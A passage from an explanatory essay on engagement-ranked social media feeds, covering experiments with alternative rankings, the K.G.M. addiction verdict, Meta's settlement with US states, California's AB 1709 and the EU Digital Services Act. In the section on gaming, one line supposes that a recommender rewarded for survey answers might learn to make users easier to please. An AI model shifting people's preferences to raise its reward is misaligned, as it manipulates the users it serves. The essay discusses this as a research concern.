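The increase on X is surprising, since X presumably tries to hold people's attention. It suggests that a platform's existing ranking may not be the best even for keeping people on the site. The increase also seems to conflict with the fall in time spent that Piccardi's team found on X. This may be because users in the longer experiment had months to adjust, and an early loss that later became a gain would match YouTube's results. But the two teams changed feeds in different ways, so comparing their results can't show whether time to adjust explains the difference.

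Users' reports of their experiences on the platforms also worsened slightly, by 0.038 SD, mostly because of the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. The feed that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones seems to offer the best trade-off, because it reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD without a significant decline in users' reported experiences.

An experiment using a browser extension probably understates what a platform could achieve. The extension works only on computers, although people mostly use social media on their phones, and it gives creators no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed. The cost could also be larger, because rivals and advertisers, who had no reason to react to an experiment, would respond to a change on that scale.

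### Feeds ranked by users' own values

The alternatives so far embody a researcher's or company's idea of a good post. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let users supply their own, based on Schwartz's list of 19 values. A language model, GPT-4o, scores each post on every value, from 0 if the post doesn't support it to 6 if it supports it strongly. Users then set a slider for each value between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more), and the system calculates:

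score = sum, over the 19 values, of (user's weight × strength of the value in the post)

A post about volunteers rescuing flood victims might score 6 for caring and 2 for achievement. If a user weights caring at 1, achievement at −0.5 and everything else at 0, the post earns 6 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 5. Tied posts stay in the order X gave them. On average, the model's scores were slightly closer to the consensus of human raters than one rater's scores were to the consensus of the other raters.

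In the first of two experiments, 141 X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers then reranked posts from each person's feed by one of their leading values, and asked which of two unlabelled feeds contained more of that value. Participants chose correctly 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and recognised the resulting feed 63.4% of the time. Those who moved a single slider recognised it more often (72.6%) than those who moved several (61.5%).

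These experiments show that people can express values through sliders and often see the result. They didn't test whether people would enjoy such a feed for months or keep returning to it. Among participants free to move all 19 sliders, the new ranking had almost no correlation with X's own (0.06). Ranking by the sliders alone would therefore discard most of what X had predicted about each person's interests, and could greatly reduce engagement. A platform could limit the loss by adding predicted engagement to the weighted sum.

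### Agreeable views, gaming and unused controls

Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference can show people more posts from their own political side. Platforms can counter this by promoting posts that appeal across political divides or by adding outside news, but in Stray's experiment the added news was one of the changes that made people's experiences worse. Showing people a wider range of views may therefore make them less satisfied.

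People will also try to game any signal that affects ranking. Some Twitter users reported or dismissed posts to help their own account or cause, and platforms have responded by capping the influence of such signals or by scoring how trustworthy each user's reports are. Surveys are harder to manipulate because the platform chooses at random whom to ask, but creators could still learn which kinds of post earn good predicted survey answers, or add a few caring phrases to raise the score a language model gives their posts. Engagement can be gamed too. In 2019, Facebook found that people abroad, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages for American identity groups, mostly reposting material that had already drawn a lot of engagement.

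Platforms can also manipulate surveys. Workshop participants noted that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. A long-horizon recommender rewarded for good survey answers might learn to make users easier to please. Better signals address premise 2, that engagement isn't what users want, but they don't remove the incentive to change users. Researchers have targeted that incentive in simulations by penalising preference shift.

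A more basic problem with controls is that on most platforms at most a few percent of users use them, apart from the follow button. Defaults matter far more. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. One platform increased the use of its controls up to tenfold by measures such as prompting people or putting a control on every post.

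A few users' choices can still improve the feed for everyone else. In 2022, Facebook used clicks on the "X" in the corner of posts to train a model that predicted what other people would dislike. Adding its predictions to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. On Bluesky, people can choose a whole feed instead of adjusting settings. Members of Stray's team are building open-source feeds for Bluesky through the GreenEarth project, according to Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

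## What courts and regulators have done about engagement-driven design

Platforms have little commercial reason to make their feeds less engaging. The law could change this by making platforms pay for the harm their feeds cause, or by imposing the same limits on all of them. Courts and legislatures in the United States have tried both, mainly to protect children. The European Union has used a law that also covers adults.

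### The K.G.M. verdict

A Californian known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley, was the first person to take a social media addiction claim to a jury verdict. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said that compulsive use had contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. She sued Meta, YouTube's owner Google, TikTok and Snap. TikTok and Snap settled before trial.

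Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore argued that the companies had designed their products negligently and failed to warn of the dangers. According to the Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, they pointed to endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, and jurors were told to ignore the content of the posts and videos she saw. She had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not that it was the only cause.

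In the trial Duffy covers in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, Meta blamed the plaintiff's difficult childhood. YouTube said its records showed that she used it only briefly each day, and her lawyer replied that she often watched without logging in.

On 25 March 2026, the jury found both companies liable on all counts and awarded $3 million in compensation. It also found that they had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud" and added $3 million in punitive damages, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The jurors, who were not unanimous, assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, so Meta owes $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million.

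Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. Google said the case was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it called a streaming platform, not a social media site. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies have appealed.

The verdict is weak evidence for Russell's argument. The jury decided that the design of two products had substantially harmed one person, which could be true even if no recommender had changed her tastes or gained from changing them.

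### What a verdict costs a company

During the argument over punitive damages, Kaley's lawyer showed the jury a jar of M&Ms, each representing a billion dollars of the companies' worth, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The whole award was less than a hundredth of the amount one M&M represented. At its 2025 revenue of $201 billion, Meta takes in its $4.2 million share of the award in about 11 minutes.

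The other claims could cost Meta much more than this verdict. Duffy counted over 1,500 similar cases at the time of the verdict. If Meta lost $4.2 million in each of 1,500 cases, it would owe $6.3 billion, or about 3% of one year's revenue. The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* (2026) reports that by late October, young people and their families had filed more than 3,300 lawsuits in California's state courts alone. At the same amount per case, Meta would owe about $14 billion, though many plaintiffs would probably lose or receive less.

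A company would also change its ranking only if it expected the change to save more than it cost. If a new feed cost Meta 1% of its revenue, or about $2.6 billion a year, it would have to prevent roughly 620 lost cases a year, at $4.2 million each, to pay for itself. This estimate leaves out legal fees and damage to Meta's reputation. But much of the liability is for harm that has already happened, and a new feed would not reduce that part.

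### Test cases that ended in settlements

Judges chose K.G.M.'s case as a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. By early November, no later Los Angeles bellwether brought by an individual had reached a verdict. The plaintiff in a trial planned for July settled with TikTok, Snap and YouTube and dropped his claims against Meta. Another teenager dropped her remaining claims in August after settling with TikTok. In the next trial, which combined two teenagers' cases, Meta settled in late October and Snap on 2 November, just before opening statements.

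Meta paid two teenagers a combined $7 million, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. That averages $3.5 million each, close to Meta's share of the K.G.M. award. But companies may pay more to keep a test case from a jury than to settle an ordinary claim.

Legal scholars interviewed by Bansal (2026) for *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* point out that settlements set no precedent and leave both sides with less information about what the remaining cases are worth. One of them, Gregory Dickinson, thinks the companies have decent defences because it is hard to prove that a particular feature harmed a particular person. But he thinks the companies don't trust juries to accept those defences.

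School districts' lawsuits have had mixed results. YouTube has agreed in principle to pay districts about $3 billion and add safeguards for teenagers, according to BolNews' *YouTube's $3B Settlement in US School District Lawsuits*. The deal still needs approval from a majority of the participating districts. In the same month, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four districts, as Curley (2026) reports in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

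In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, the largest penalty against the company, for misleading people about how it handled their data. The penalty has little to do with engagement ranking. Meta says it will appeal.

### The states' trial and Meta's settlement

On 18 August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland. They alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. The trial ended on 26 August, when Meta settled with nearly every state without admitting wrongdoing. The judge has since approved the agreement, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026).

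Meta will pay at least $12 billion over ten years, or about 0.6% of its 2025 revenue each year. Roughly another $5 billion depends on its competitors accepting similar obligations. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these terms for users under 18:

| Feature | Now | If competitors accept similar terms |
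|---|---|---|
| Daily limit, unless a parent lifts it | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night block, unless a parent lifts it | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Notifications | Off by default at night and during school hours | Same |
| Numbers of likes and reactions | Hidden | Same |
| Feed without personalisation | Available as an option | Same |

Only the last row directly concerns how Meta orders posts, and that option takes effect only if teenagers or their parents choose it. Few are likely to, since an internal document cited at the K.G.M. trial showed that 1.1% of teenage users had turned on Meta's existing daily limit, according to The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement*. Critics quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) object that the deal leaves infinite scroll and the default algorithms in place.

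The daily limit weakens Meta's incentive to rank posts for engagement. Once a teenager has used up two hours, a more gripping feed can't get Meta any more of their time that day. But Meta still gains by getting someone who spends 40 minutes a day to spend 90. The night block may also weaken the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among students, since a teenager who is locked out misses less if friends are locked out too. However, direct messages still work at night, and teenagers can still use other apps.

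Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that competitors should join because teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". TikTok agreed to similar-looking changes in September, when it settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it. Keller's *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (2026) criticises such terms, describing Meta's payment as a bounty to state officials for imposing rules on its competitors. She has found no precedent for it. Each company would lose less by complying if its competitors had the same limits, but these payments give states a financial reason to spread terms that a company under investigation helped to write.

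An independent auditor will check whether Meta is carrying out the changes, with far more access to its raw data and internal documents than outside researchers have had. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential.

### State laws on children's feeds

Some legislatures have restricted personalised feeds directly. In 2024, New York passed a law restricting algorithmic feeds for under-18s unless a parent consents, and California passed its own restrictions. A federal appeals court later ruled that companies would have to take part individually to contest how California's restrictions applied to them, and Meta then sued, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025).

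California's newer law, AB 1709, goes further by barring platforms from giving under-16s personalised feeds, autoplay and similar features from 1 January 2027. A knowing violation can cost up to $50,000 per affected child, according to da Costa's *Meta, Google, and TikTok Sue California Over Teen Social Media Law*. At the maximum rate, penalties for 52,000 children would total $2.6 billion, or 1% of Meta's annual revenue. If it survives the companies' lawsuit, the law would therefore create a much stronger incentive than occasional jury awards do.

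Meta, Google and TikTok sued in early November to block California's teen social media law. They argue that choosing and arranging posts is editorial judgment, which the First Amendment protects, as Katzenberger and Mak report in *Meta, TikTok, Google sue to block California teen social media law*. The companies rely heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treated platforms' curation of posts under their own content rules as protected expression. But the majority expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond solely to users' behaviour. An engagement-ranked feed comes close to that description, although real platforms also apply content rules.

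Google also says the law would break the tools it uses to help children find good videos. The 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues offers some support for this concern, because people moved to a chronological feed saw more posts from untrustworthy sources.

### Can design be separated from content?

The same dispute arises in the injury cases. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that nobody would become addicted to an Instagram that showed only videos of paint drying, even if it had the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations. On this view, the features do harm only through the posts they deliver, so suing over the design is a way to get around Section 230. The article adds that every website has to decide how to present what users post, so small forums could face the same claims as Meta. Meta made a similar argument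 when it asked the judge to overturn the K.G.M. verdict, saying that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to its platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

The plaintiffs reply that they object to what the companies built themselves and don't want to hold anyone liable for a particular post. The trial judge accepted that Section 230 didn't bar claims about "product design and other non-speech issues".

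The paint example shows that a feed needs interesting content to be habit-forming. The design may still matter, because two apps could carry the same videos and keep people watching for very different lengths of time. A company could measure the effect of autoplay or notifications by turning them off for a random group of users.

Ranking is harder to separate from content because its purpose is to choose what people see. Gauthier and colleagues found far fewer posts from news organisations in X's ranked feed than in its chronological one. A law that replaced one feed with the other would change what people read, even if it never mentioned news. The plaintiffs' argument is therefore strongest for autoplay and notifications and weakest for the ranking objective.

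Higher courts have not yet settled whether Section 230 protects companies from liability for engagement-driven design. In August, the federal appeals court for the western states held that Section 230 can be a defence against liability but doesn't give companies immunity from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). The court rejected Meta's appeal as premature, so it didn't decide whether the defence would succeed.

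### The European Union's rules

The EU's Digital Services Act covers recommender systems more directly. Each year, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to mental well-being, children and public debate. They must then reduce those risks, and the Act lists changes to recommender systems among the possible measures. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, that would be about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue, roughly what it guaranteed the American states over ten years.

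The Act also requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't profile the user. As with the option in Meta's American settlement, the default can stay the same. The version without profiling could still rank posts by engagement, for example by showing everyone the most-liked posts.

In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok might have to add effective breaks and change the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings. A preliminary finding imposes no obligations, and a company can contest it or offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision.

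The Commission also planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in late 2026 that would extend consumer protection to addictive design and other manipulative practices online. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on a text before it became law.

### Which measures reach the ranking objective

| Measure | Effect on features | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|
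| K.G.M. damages | Pressure to change those the jury heard about | No required change |
| Meta's settlement with the states | Limits on time, notifications and like counts for under-18s | Default stays; users can opt out |
| California's AB 1709 | Bars autoplay and similar features for under-16s | Bars personalised ranking for under-16s |
| EU option without profiling | None | Default stays; users can opt out |
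| EU duties to reduce risk | Can require changes | Can require changes, for adults too |

AB 1709 and the EU's risk duties come closest to regulating what recommender systems optimise for. AB 1709 removes one way of pursuing engagement from children's feeds but does not specify what a platform should maximise instead. The EU's duties could lead a platform to give less weight to predicted clicks and more to survey answers, but they largely let the company choose its method.

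Even a rule about the published formula might not be enough, because a company could still select for watch time through its A/B tests. A regulator would also have to examine how the company decides which versions to launch.
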